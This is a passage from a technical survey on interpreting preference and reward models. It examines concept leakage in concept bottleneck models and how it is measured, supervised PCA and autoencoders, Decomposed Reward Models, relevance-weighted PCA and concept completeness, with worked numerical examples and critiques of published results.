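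The sequential model had a lower error than the predictor with true values for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues nevertheless describe both the sequential and independent models as similar to that predictor, and conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. The sequential model's concept scores were trained without the grade, so training on the target cannot be the only source of leakage. One plausible reason is that more obvious bone spurs get higher graded scores and go with worse arthritis.

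According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Mahinpei and colleagues also showed in 2021 that graded scores, such as probabilities and logits, let the target predictor use information about the target or about other concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as evidence that scores rounded to 0 or 1 also leak, though less. Parisini and colleagues instead say that an independently trained model with rounded scores has no leakage by definition. In principle, a rounded score can leak, but only through its mistakes. For example, if a model wrongly marks long replies as hedged, the rounded score contains some information about length.

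A later paper, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explains that concept labels don't prevent any of this because the concept loss rewards a unit for containing everything needed to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the extreme case, a unit could encode the whole input and still predict its concept perfectly.

Concept accuracy cannot rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on computer-generated images of coloured shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted every concept and every target correctly. When the true concept values replaced the models' own predictions, the first model was as accurate as a head trained directly on those values, but the second was 67 percentage points less accurate.

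### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to raise $\lambda$. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduced leakage but never eliminated it, which is consistent with the calculation above. Each type of model had a minimum level of leakage, which was higher for models that passed logits to the head than for those that passed probabilities. Above a $\lambda$ of about 10, some models stopped learning the target properly, and in others leakage rose again.

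Two common features of preference models also increased leakage in their experiments. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear head when the target depended on combinations of concepts increased it in 7 of 9. If a judge's rule is not linear, training with a linear head can cause the concept scores to encode combinations that the head cannot represent. The weights are then still easy to read, but they no longer apply to the concepts they are labeled with.

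Rounding the scores removes the gap between 0.1 and 0.4 in the worked example, but it also removes legitimate information. If the model gives one reply a 55% chance of being hedged and another a 99% chance, both get the same rounded score. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy that Galliamov and colleagues found with yes-or-no scores.

Independent training does not use predicted scores to train the target predictor, so the predictor cannot learn to use extra information hidden in them. This lowers accuracy when the concept list leaves out something important, as the experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga below show.

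Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models, the method proposed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise the extra information directly. Let $z_j$ be the unit for concept $j$. The method minimises $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that the unit carries about the input $X$ once the true concept is known. This quantity is impractical to compute, so the training loss uses a substitute:

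$$L = L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j \big(f_j(x) - g(c_j)\big)^2$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the unit's average value for input $x$. For a yes-or-no concept, $g(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If the concept is hedging, the penalty pulls the unit towards 3 for every reply that hedges and towards −3 for every other reply, whatever else is true of the reply. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit, which prevents tiny differences in its value from reliably carrying extra information. If two groups of replies differed by 0.3 on a unit, someone who saw only that unit's noisy value could tell them apart only 56% of the time. An analyst can also correct a unit more simply, by setting it to 3 or −3 instead of choosing a percentile.

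To test the method, the researchers left some known attributes off the concept list and checked whether the units contained them anyway. For each hidden attribute, they measured the share of uncertainty that the units removed beyond what the true concepts removed. The table shows this share and the accuracy on the target, both in per cent, for computer-generated 3D scenes and the bird photographs.

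| Model | Scenes: hidden information | Scenes: accuracy | Birds: hidden information | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Plain bottleneck | 18.1 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2 | 32.2 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 30.1 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On the scenes, the listed concepts seem to support only about 30% accuracy. The plain bottleneck reached 100% because its units also carried hidden attributes. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the concepts fully explained the target. Even a small leakage score can hide a large effect on accuracy. In the weak-penalty row, the model still got every case right with only 2.5% of the hidden information left.

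The plain bottleneck's units also carried information about attributes that were irrelevant to the target. On the scenes, they removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation, which was not needed for the task. With the minimal model, this figure was zero at every penalty strength.

The results on photographs are less impressive. The strong penalty lowered accuracy on the birds by about four points, and the drop in hidden information, from 3.8% to 2.4%, is small compared with an uncertainty of about one point on each figure. Concept accuracy also fell slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%. On CIFAR-10, another set of photographs, the strong penalty reduced hidden information only from 18.5% to 17.6%. According to the paper, complete removal is difficult on varied data. Replies to legal questions are varied too, so a developer of a preference model would have to check whether the penalty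 removed much.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn their first inequality into a score for each concept by taking the difference between the two sides and dividing it by the entropy of the target:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat C_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

The hedging score in the worked example has the maximum CTL of 1. The corresponding measure for interconcept leakage, ICL, compares the information two predicted scores share with the information the two true concepts share. Both measures were close to zero for independently trained models with rounded scores. Across eight datasets, models with higher CTL tended to lose more accuracy when given true concept values, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

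The oracle impurity score, an older measure, is computed by training a small network to predict each concept from every other concept's score. In the same tests, its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the measure itself was well above zero even for models with rounded concept scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* found it more useful, with rank correlations with hidden information between 0.66 and 0.90 on five datasets. The two findings are compatible if the measure ranks models reasonably well but has no meaningful zero.

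CTL examines one concept at a time. It can be zero if a score loses information about its own concept and gains the same amount from elsewhere. Makonnen and colleagues instead measure $I(Y; \hat C \mid C)$, the information all the scores together carry about the target once the true concepts are known. They train one classifier to predict the target from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. If the average loss is 0.60 for the first classifier and 0.45 for the second, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.15. In simulations with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally moved in the right direction, but some were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. Boosted decision trees gave the most stable results.

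Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by their correlation with the target, weakest first. They train one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted scores, and repeat this as they add concepts. Weakly related concepts should predict the target poorly, so if the classifier trained on predicted scores does much better, it must be using leaked information. Their measure is the gap in F1 score between the two classifiers, averaged over every number of concepts.

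Skirzyński and colleagues ran a test that needs no concept labels, in which they rounded each model's concept scores to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the model's answer for any concept. But in the robot task, for models whose concept labels came from an automated pipeline, it lowered accuracy about as much as entering the true concept values did. Those models had therefore been using the exact size of the scores.

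| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| CTL and ICL (Parisini and colleagues) | Concept labels | Information spread over several scores |
| Conditional information (Makonnen and colleagues) | Concept labels and two well-calibrated classifiers | Small amounts of leakage in small datasets |
| F1 gap (Debole and colleagues) | Concept labels | Codes that only a nonlinear classifier can read |
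| Rounding the model's own answers (Skirzyński and colleagues) | Only inputs and targets | Loss of real uncertainty, which also lowers accuracy |

The measures that use concept labels treat those labels as the truth, which causes two problems for preference data. First, they can count legitimate information as leakage. A yes-or-no label for hedging is the same for a reply with one caveat as for a reply with ten. If the judge dislikes heavy hedging in particular, a score that captures the amount of hedging will predict the verdict better than the label does, and the measures will count this as leakage even though the score is about hedging. Second, they can miss leakage when the labels reflect the verdict, as may have happened when Calderon and colleagues used Gemini both to judge the replies and to label the concepts. None of the measures will detect this, because they all subtract whatever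 information the labels contain.

A low leakage score can also mean that the model doesn't use its named concepts. Parisini and colleagues examined concept embedding models, which describe each concept with a probability but base the prediction on vectors. When they gave the concept labels more influence in training, CTL and ICL fell for the probabilities, but the vectors carried more information about the other concepts. They also cite an earlier experiment on the birds in which removing up to 90% of the labelled concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. An analyst who measured only the probabilities would have found little leakage in scores that had little effect on the decision. A side channel can also keep measured leakage low, because it lets extra information reach the prediction without passing through the concept scores. A leakage measurement should therefore come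 with a check that the prediction depends on the concept scores, for example by shuffling them between inputs and counting how many predictions change.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. When a concept list is incomplete, the input contains information about the target that the concepts lack, so $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is above zero, and faithful concept scores cannot supply that information. A developer then has to accept lower accuracy, give up on concepts, or let the extra information in by some route. Since lists are nearly always incomplete and most users care about accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga considers the last option the only practical one.

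He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone. *Sufficiency* means that the remainders together hold everything relevant to the target that the concepts lack:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

*Localization* means that what a concept adds to the prediction stays in the part that a correction changes:

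$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where the subscript $-i$ stands for all the other concepts. If the remainder held a second copy of the hedging information, the left side would be too small.

To encourage benign leakage, he adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts the target after every concept score has been set to its true value. With a flexible enough head, and assuming that corrections leave the remainder untouched, the lowest value this loss can reach is

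$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the loss maximises the useful information in the remainder, which is the sufficiency condition. He has no such proof for localization. He hypothesises that neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where the correction puts it is simpler than storing another copy elsewhere.

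His main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independent model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts, 500 additional unnamed units and a heavy weight on the new loss identified 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 for the hybrid and 0.939 for the independent model. The hybrid also benefited from corrections, while large hybrids trained without the new loss did not.

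He then found that the hybrid and independent models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the new loss, the hybrid shared only 2.0. He concludes that the well-trained hybrid uses the concepts much as the clean model does, and that anyone who calls it less interpretable should say by what definition. He adds that a clean model's explanation is also partial when the concept list is incomplete.

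This is good evidence that leakage doesn't necessarily make corrections useless. But he doesn't address the risk that a model relies on accidental correlations, which he considers a legitimate concern but one common to all neural networks. In earlier work on side channels, Verghese and colleagues assumed much the same two conditions and still found no limit to the damage a single accurate correction can do.

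The argument is weaker when the aim is to explain a decision. The hybrid's additional 26 points of accuracy came from unnamed units, so for many birds the named concepts alone would not have produced the model's answer. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't reveal this, because 500 small weights can together move a score more than a few large ones. If each unnamed unit had a weight of 0.05 and varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, together they would typically move a species' score by about 1.1. A one-standard-deviation change in a named concept with a weight of 1 would move it by 1 if that concept had the same standard deviation.

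Accuracy also has a different role when the bottleneck model is a surrogate for a judge. The judge already makes the decisions, so the surrogate doesn't need to make them well. A gap in accuracy between a clean surrogate and an opaque one is a useful warning about the concept list or the head, and leakage would hide that gap. His practical argument applies fully only when the bottleneck model is the product, such as a reward model a developer will use for training.

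Where the model stores the extra information also matters. In the worked example it was inside the hedging score, so the explanation credited hedging with an effect it didn't have. If the model keeps the extra information in separate units, the analyst can add up those units' contributions and show the total as its own row in the table. Suppose the gap between two replies to the tenant is 1.2, of which the named concepts contribute 0.3 and the unnamed units 0.9. The table then shows that the named concepts don't account for most of the gap.

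## How preference labels can enter PCA and autoencoders

An analyst without a list of concepts can run PCA on embedding differences or hidden vectors and try to name the directions it finds. But ordinary PCA ranks directions by variance and doesn't use the verdicts, so the direction for the concept that determines every verdict can rank last.

Suppose we describe each of four pairs of replies by two numbers: how much longer A is than B, and how many more concrete steps A gives. The four embedding differences are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and A wins when it gives more concrete steps. Length has a variance of 9 and concrete steps a variance of 1, so PCA's first component is length, which accounts for 90% of the variance. An analyst who keeps only that component keeps length and loses concrete steps. But length doesn't predict which reply wins, since A wins one of the two pairs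 in which it is longer and one of the two in which it is shorter.

Rescaling both numbers to a variance of 1 doesn't help. Every direction then has the same variance, and the first component is arbitrary.

### Screening variables and maximising dependence

In 2006, Bair and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called "supervised principal components". They measure how strongly each variable is associated with the label, drop the variables that fall below a threshold, and run ordinary PCA on the rest. In the example, the correlation with the verdict is 0 for length and 1 for concrete steps, so screening drops length and PCA runs on concrete steps alone.

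This works if the deciding concept has its own variables, but the entries of an embedding rarely correspond to single concepts. Suppose each of the same four pairs is instead represented by two entries, the sum and the difference of its original numbers, each divided by √2. Both entries correlate with the verdict at 0.32 in absolute value, so any threshold keeps both or drops both, and PCA on both finds length again.

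Barshan and colleagues avoided this problem in 2011 by searching over directions instead of entries. *Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis* (2025) describes their method as a popular example of a family that looks for the directions with the greatest statistical dependence on the label. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). As the tutorial *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) explains, correlation detects only linear relationships, but two variables are independent exactly when every bounded continuous function of one is uncorrelated with every such function of the other. HSIC therefore uses similarity measures called kernels to map both variables into large spaces of functions, then adds up the squared covariances between the two spaces.

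Let $X$ hold one embedding difference per row, let $L_{ij}$ be the kernel's similarity between the labels of pairs $i$ and $j$, and let $H$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean. With a linear kernel for the embeddings, the method chooses orthogonal directions $U$ to solve

$$\max_{U^\top U = I} \; \operatorname{tr}\big(U^\top X^\top H L H X U\big)$$

The solution consists of the eigenvectors of $X^\top H L H X$ with the largest eigenvalues. With a preference label, there is only one useful eigenvector, whatever kernel the analyst picks for the labels. To see why, write $t_i = 1$ if A won pair $i$ and $t_i = -1$ if B won. A kernel on two values can return only three numbers: $p$ for two wins, $q$ for two losses, and $r$ for one of each. Every such kernel has the form

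$$L_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,(t_i + t_j) + \gamma\, t_i t_j, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p + q - 2r}{4}$$

Centring removes every term that is constant along a row or a column, which leaves

$$H L H = \gamma\,(Ht)(Ht)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so $X^\top H L H X$ has rank one too (or zero, if the kernel does not distinguish wins from losses). Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is $X^\top H t$, which points from the average embedding difference in pairs that B won to the average in pairs that A won. Asking for ten components gives this direction and nine arbitrary ones at right angles to it.

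In the example, the two averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the method picks concrete steps. It also does so with the mixed entries, because the averages rotate with the data. But the method returns only one direction, so if a judge likes concrete steps and dislikes hedging, that direction mixes the two concepts.

The direction can also include concepts that don't affect the verdict. Suppose that longer replies usually give more concrete steps, with three pairs at each of (3, 1) and (−3, −1) for every one at each of (−3, 1) and (3, −1). The averages become (1.5, 1) and (−1.5, −1). The direction now gives length 1.5 times the weight of concrete steps, although steps still decide every verdict.

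Partial least squares, an older technique, is one of several ways to get more directions. It finds a direction, removes what that direction accounts for, and starts again. *Supervised Linear Dimension-Reduction Methods* (2021) shows that this amounts to repeating Barshan's method with a linear label kernel. In the correlated example, two rounds are enough to predict every verdict. But the first direction is still mostly length, so someone naming the directions one by one would start with the wrong concept.

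The same paper adds an unsupervised component to Barshan's objective. A simple version would score each direction by its variance plus $\mu$ times its squared covariance with the verdict. In the original four-point example, length scores 9 and concrete steps score $1 + \mu$, so concrete steps come first only if $\mu$ is above 8. The ranking of concepts therefore depends on the analyst's choice of $\mu$.

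Richer labels remove the limit at its source. If five judges rule on the same pairs, their verdicts can support up to five directions.

*Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis* computes a covariance as well as a mean for each class, but comparing covariances adds little for pairs of replies. If each pair appears in both orders, the embedding differences for pairs that A won are the negatives of those for pairs that B won. The two groups therefore have the same covariance, and only their means distinguish them.

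### Adding a prediction loss

An autoencoder compresses an input with an encoder $e$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $d$. If both are linear and training minimises squared error, the hidden units span the same space as the leading principal components, so the autoencoder has the same blind spot as PCA. A supervised autoencoder, which Le and colleagues studied in 2018, also predicts the label from the hidden units. With $\ell$ as the logistic loss, one form of the training loss is

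$$\lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert^2 + \mu\, \ell\big(t,\, v \cdot e(x)\big)$$

Suppose the autoencoder has one hidden unit, which can encode either length or concrete steps in the four-point example. Encoding length leaves an average squared error of 1 and a prediction loss of 0.69, which is no better than guessing. Encoding concrete steps leaves a squared error of 9 but can bring the prediction loss close to 0. It gives a lower total loss than encoding length only if $\mu$ is above about 11.5.

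With two hidden units, the autoencoder can rebuild the input perfectly and predict every verdict at any value of $\mu$. Independent mixtures of the units would do equally well, as with the 32-unit surrogate layer of Wedgwood and colleagues. A prediction loss therefore determines only which information the hidden layer keeps when it is too small to keep all of it.

Ritchie, Scott and colleagues developed a linear counterpart that handles prediction and dimension reduction together, for both regression and classification. They contrast it with earlier supervised PCA methods, which either worked in stages, as screening does, or used the labels indirectly.

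The same trade is possible for sparse autoencoders. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* suggests accepting somewhat worse reconstruction in exchange for a better match to the difference in reward between two responses. The commenter expects the resulting features to have a cleaner effect on the reward, but reports no experiment.

### Decomposed Reward Models

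Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, apply PCA to preference data in a different way. They put the labels into the vectors before running PCA, by always subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one. For pair $i$, with penultimate-layer vectors $\phi$, this gives

$$z_i = \phi(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})$$

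Each principal component of these vectors then serves as the weight vector of a reward head. A hidden layer of 2,048 units yields 2,048 components. PCA does not determine which direction along a component is better, so Luo and colleagues use both the component and its opposite. They call the result a Decomposed Reward Model.

The vectors were computed from about 550,000 preference pairs, some labeled by humans and some by GPT models. The hidden layers came from two existing reward models, based on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. Keeping 50 components and their opposites gave 100 heads.

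To serve a new user, the method weights the heads by how well each one predicts a few of that user's choices. If head $i$ has an average logistic loss of $\mathcal{L}_i$ on those choices, its weight is

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathcal{L}_j}}$$

Luo and colleagues tested this on five attributes from the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset, using five labelled pairs per attribute to set the weights. The table shows the results for the Gemma model. The "trained head" is a single head trained on the same 550,000 pairs, and the random heads are 100 vectors with weights drawn from a uniform distribution.

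| Attribute | Trained head | Best single PCA head | Random heads, weighted | PCA heads, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.713 | 0.789 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.871 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.953 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Humour and entertainment | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.907 | 0.975 |
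| Overall | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.848 | 0.900 |

The third column needs care because Luo and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of 100 heads separately for each attribute. The smallest test sets have only a little over 80 pairs. If all 100 heads performed at chance, the best would still score about 0.64 on 84 pairs. The humour score of 0.964 is far above that, and its lead over the trained head is equivalent to about 23 more correct pairs out of 84, which is too large for selection alone to explain.

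The lead on linguistic creativity, 0.885 against 0.817, is less than two standard errors even before allowing for the selection of the best head. The overall lead, 0.735 against 0.714, is even weaker evidence. With a little over 400 pairs in total, the standard error is about 0.022, and the best of four equally good heads would on average lead by that much by chance. On the Llama model, the best single head scored slightly lower overall than the trained head, at 0.839 against 0.853.

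Even the humour result doesn't show that a head measures humour. The component that did best on humour also tied for best on user-friendliness, and a head that scored informality could plausibly do well on both. Another component did best on storytelling and on linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the heads by hand to find out what each represents.

The random heads are the more informative comparison for the weighted results because both use the same five labelled pairs. The random heads reached 0.848 overall, so about 72% of the improvement over the trained head came from adapting to those pairs, without PCA. The rest, from 0.848 to 0.900, came from using PCA directions instead of random ones.

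The size of that advantage is uncertain. On Gemma, the random baseline fell to 0.771 when its weights were Gaussian instead of uniform, but on Llama the Gaussian baseline scored higher, at 0.875 against 0.823. In such high-dimensional spaces, the two kinds of weights should give almost identical results if both have a mean of zero, so either the uniform weights had a nonzero mean or the results depend heavily on which 100 vectors were drawn. The reported standard deviations cover different sets of labelled pairs, so they don't show how much the scores would change with a new draw of random heads. PCA heads did beat both random baselines overall on both models, including on RewardBench, where they scored 0.814 on Gemma against 0.787 for the better baseline.

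Luo and colleagues also ran the method on gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned language model rather than a reward model. On RewardBench, the method scored 0.830, compared with 0.759 for a trained head and 0.770 for random heads. On RPR, it scored 0.796, compared with 0.746 for the trained head and 0.630 for random heads. The paper's text reports gains of 7.8% and 26% over the trained head, but those are the gains over random heads. The gains over the trained head are 9.4% and 6.7%.

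Using more heads improved the results, up to about 100 heads, and RewardBench accuracy levelled off at about 15 labelled pairs. With only three pairs, the results were unstable and fewer heads sometimes worked better.

### Where the labels go in that PCA

Luo and colleagues justify using PCA by arguing that training a reward head and finding a principal component are closely related problems. They describe the relationship as approximate. The calculations below check their argument and are not from the paper.

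Let $m$ be the average of the vectors $z_i$, and let $M$ be their second-moment matrix, the average of $z_i z_i^\top$. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair changes $z_i$ to $-z_i$ but leaves $z_i z_i^\top$ unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. $M$ therefore stays the same no matter which labels are reversed, so the labels affect only $m$.

Standard PCA subtracts the average before finding directions, so it uses the eigenvectors of

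$$C = M - m m^\top$$

In the four-point example, the chosen-minus-rejected vectors are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (−3, 1) and (3, 1). Their average, $m$, is (0, 1), and $M$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Centring subtracts $m$ and changes those entries to 9 and 0. Concrete steps then have no variance, because the chosen reply always has exactly one unit more than the rejected one. Centring has therefore removed the deciding concept and left length with 100% of the variance. Barshan's method would have returned the direction of $m$.

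Luo and colleagues appear to have centred their data. Their derivation assumes vectors with a mean of zero, and they report using scikit-learn's default settings. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *PCA* centres the input but does not rescale it.

On real data the effect of centring is usually smaller. If chosen replies exceed rejected ones by an average of 0.3 on some axis, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1, centring lowers the second moment on that axis from 1.09 to 1.00. This would hardly change the ranking of components. With a difference this small, the labels also contribute little to the components, with or without centring.

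The argument linking the two problems starts from the usual objective for a reward head $w$, with a penalty on large weights:

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(w \cdot z)\big] - \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad \nabla J(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - \sigma(w \cdot z))\, z\big] - 2\lambda w$$

For small scores, Luo and colleagues replace $1 - \sigma(s)$ by $\frac{1}{2} + cs$ for a constant $c$. With the mean of $z$ set to zero, the first part drops out, and setting the gradient to zero gives

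$$M w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\, w$$

This looks like the equation for a principal component, but the paper doesn't state the value of $c$, which is −1/4. The equation is therefore $M w = -8\lambda w$. A second-moment matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and $\lambda$ is positive, so the only solution is $w = 0$.

Even without the approximation, centred vectors contain no overall preference for a head to learn. Because $\log \sigma$ is concave, if the average of $z$ is zero, no head can have a higher average $\log \sigma$ than $\log \sigma(0)$, the value for a head that scores every response 0. If we force $w$ to have length 1 instead of penalising its size, the direction with the *least* variance maximises the small-score approximation, whereas the first principal component is the direction with the most.

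Keeping the average gives a usable answer. The gradient becomes approximately $\frac{1}{2} m - \frac{1}{4} M w - 2\lambda w$, and setting it to zero gives

$$w = 2\,(M + 8\lambda I)^{-1} m$$

The labels enter through $m$, and the inverse matrix reduces the weight on directions with large second moments. In the four-point example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution is (0, 1.11), with no weight on length. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w$ points in the same direction as $m$, as in Barshan's method. In the correlated example, where $m$ is (1.5, 1), the solution approaches (0, 2) as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so the misleading weight on length disappears.

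If the labels barely enter the PCA, the heads may work so well because of how the feature extractors were trained. Both main extractors were reward models that had already learned from preferences, which may have made the largest variations in their penultimate layers relevant to people's choices. In both models, the first component alone did about as well on RewardBench as the trained head, which fits this explanation. The language model gemma-2-9b-it is not a clean control, because developers commonly use preference data to tune language models too.

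The other candidate is the step that sets the weights. Each component appears as two heads, $w_i$ and $-w_i$. Let $\bar s_i$ be the average amount by which $w_i$ scores the chosen response above the rejected one on the new user's pairs. Since $\log \sigma(s) - \log \sigma(-s) = s$, the two heads' weights have the ratio $e^{\bar s_i}$. If $\bar s_i$ is 0, the weights are equal and the heads cancel. When these score differences are small, the combined head is roughly proportional to the average of the user's chosen-minus-rejected vectors, after projection onto the 50 components. So the new labels also enter through a mean, but here no centring step removes it.

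This might also explain PCA's advantage over random heads. On average, 100 random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions capture only about 5% of a vector's squared length. Even if nobody had labelled the 550,000 pairs, the leading 50 principal components would capture more of the variance than any other 50 directions, so they would usually retain more of what distinguishes two responses.

An analyst can test this explanation by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs, repeating the PCA, and comparing both the components and the final accuracy with the original results. If neither changes much, the labels affected the result through the training of the layer or the user's few pairs rather than through the PCA.

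### Weighting activations by their effect on the output

PCA can also ignore what the rest of the network does with a layer. A direction may vary a great deal and have no effect on the output. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, address this with principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). For each input, they take the activations $a$ and a second vector $c$ that describes how the output responds to small changes in each activation. (This $c$ is unrelated to the constant above.) The relevance of a set of directions $U$ is

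$$R = (U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)$$

PRCA finds the directions with the greatest average relevance, which are the leading eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}[a c^\top + c a^\top]$. A direction scores highly if the activations $a$ are large along it and the output's response $c$ to them has the same sign. If $c$ equals $a$, PRCA reduces to PCA without centring. The labels don't appear in the formula, but they affect the result through the trained network's responses.

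PRCA was tested on image classifiers, with 10,000 activation vectors for each of 50 ImageNet classes. Only one direction was kept and used to rank the patches of an image by relevance. The patches were then removed in that order to measure how quickly the network's output fell. Lower scores mean a faster fall and therefore a better ranking. On the VGG16 network, PRCA scored 5.36, PCA 7.92 and a random direction 9.28. On NFNet, PRCA scored 3.84 and PCA 6.64, which was worse than the 5.46 for a random direction. On a scene classifier, PRCA's lead over PCA (3.80 against 3.89) was well within the margin of error.

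PRCA has a similar single-direction problem on the last hidden layer of a reward model. The head is linear, so the response $c$ is the head's weight vector $w$ for every input. If $\bar a$ is the average activation, the matrix becomes $\bar a w^\top + w \bar a^\top$, which has at most one positive eigenvalue. The corresponding direction lies halfway between those of $\bar a$ and $w$. An analyst who wants several concepts has to use an earlier layer, where $c$ varies between inputs because nonlinear steps follow.

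With pairs, the order of subtraction also matters. If the analyst subtracts one response from the other in random order, $\bar a$ is close to zero and PRCA finds almost nothing. The analyst can avoid this by always subtracting the response that the network scores lower from the one it scores higher.

A second method by Chormai and colleagues, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, divides a layer into several groups of directions. It favors solutions in which each group is highly relevant to some inputs, and discourages those in which one group has all the relevance. In VGG16's recognition of basketball, four groups separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. In an extended version of the patch test on VGG16, these groups scored 2.81, compared with 3.20 for a version that ignored the output's response and 4.07 for random groups. On NFNet, the method scored 1.96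 with or without the output's response.

With a closed judge, an analyst can apply either method only to a surrogate.

### Completeness

Variance measures how much of a layer a set of directions preserves. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure instead how much of the prediction the directions preserve. They compute a score for each concept, train a small network to rebuild the layer from those scores alone, and pass the rebuilt layer through the rest of the original network. With $a_r$ as the accuracy of guessing, the completeness of the concepts is

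$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from concept scores} - a_r}{\text{accuracy of the original network} - a_r}$$

Suppose a surrogate agrees with a judge on 80% of pairs, and agreement falls to 71% when only five concept scores pass through. Guessing would give 50%, so the five concepts have a completeness of (0.71 − 0.50)/(0.80 − 0.50), or 0.7. In the four-point example, length accounts for 90% of the variance but has a completeness of 0, while concrete steps account for 10% and have a completeness of 1.

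Completeness is a property of a set of concepts and is hard to divide among the individual concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a target that depends on whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts is present. If one concept is missing, predictions are no better than chance, so completeness is 0. Adding that last concept raises it to 1.

Yeh and colleagues also prove that PCA finds the most complete set of a given size if completeness is measured by squared error instead of accuracy and several conditions hold. The most demanding condition is that the rest of the network preserves distances, so two inputs are as far apart in the output as they are in the layer. The network must also predict every label perfectly, and the map that rebuilds the layer must be linear. Yeh and colleagues call these assumptions extremely stringent.

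A reward head badly violates the condition on distances because it reduces thousands of numbers to one. The vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1) are six units apart, but a head that uses only the second coordinate, concrete steps, gives them the same score.

Yeh and colleagues therefore train concept directions directly for completeness. They add one term that keeps each concept close to its nearest examples and another that pushes the concepts apart. They tested this on artificial images with 15 kinds of shape, five of which determined the labels. People who saw the ten image patches closest to each direction identified all five relevant shapes from the trained directions and an average of 3.9 from PCA. The average was 3.75 when the patches were grouped by similarity. PCA did better than its theory suggests. Only eight people, all graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning, tried each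 method.

Four trained concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative. Yeh and colleagues tested each concept's effect by adding phrases close to it to the end of reviews. The average predicted score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 and 0.364 for two of the concepts, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 for the other two. The phrases for the strongest concept included "wasting my time with a comment but this movie", and its most common word was "worst". The concepts clearly influence the classifier, but they are mostly kinds of praise and complaint, so they are close to the positive and negative labels themselves.

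A preference model makes this problem worse. In its last hidden layer, the head's weight vector is a single direction with a completeness of 1, because the score depends on nothing else in that layer. The most accurate name for this direction would be "what the model prefers". An analyst could report that one concept fully accounts for the judge's choice of reply A in the deposit case, and the tenant would still not know whether hedging affected the choice.

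## Extracting concepts from the last hidden layer of a trained preference network

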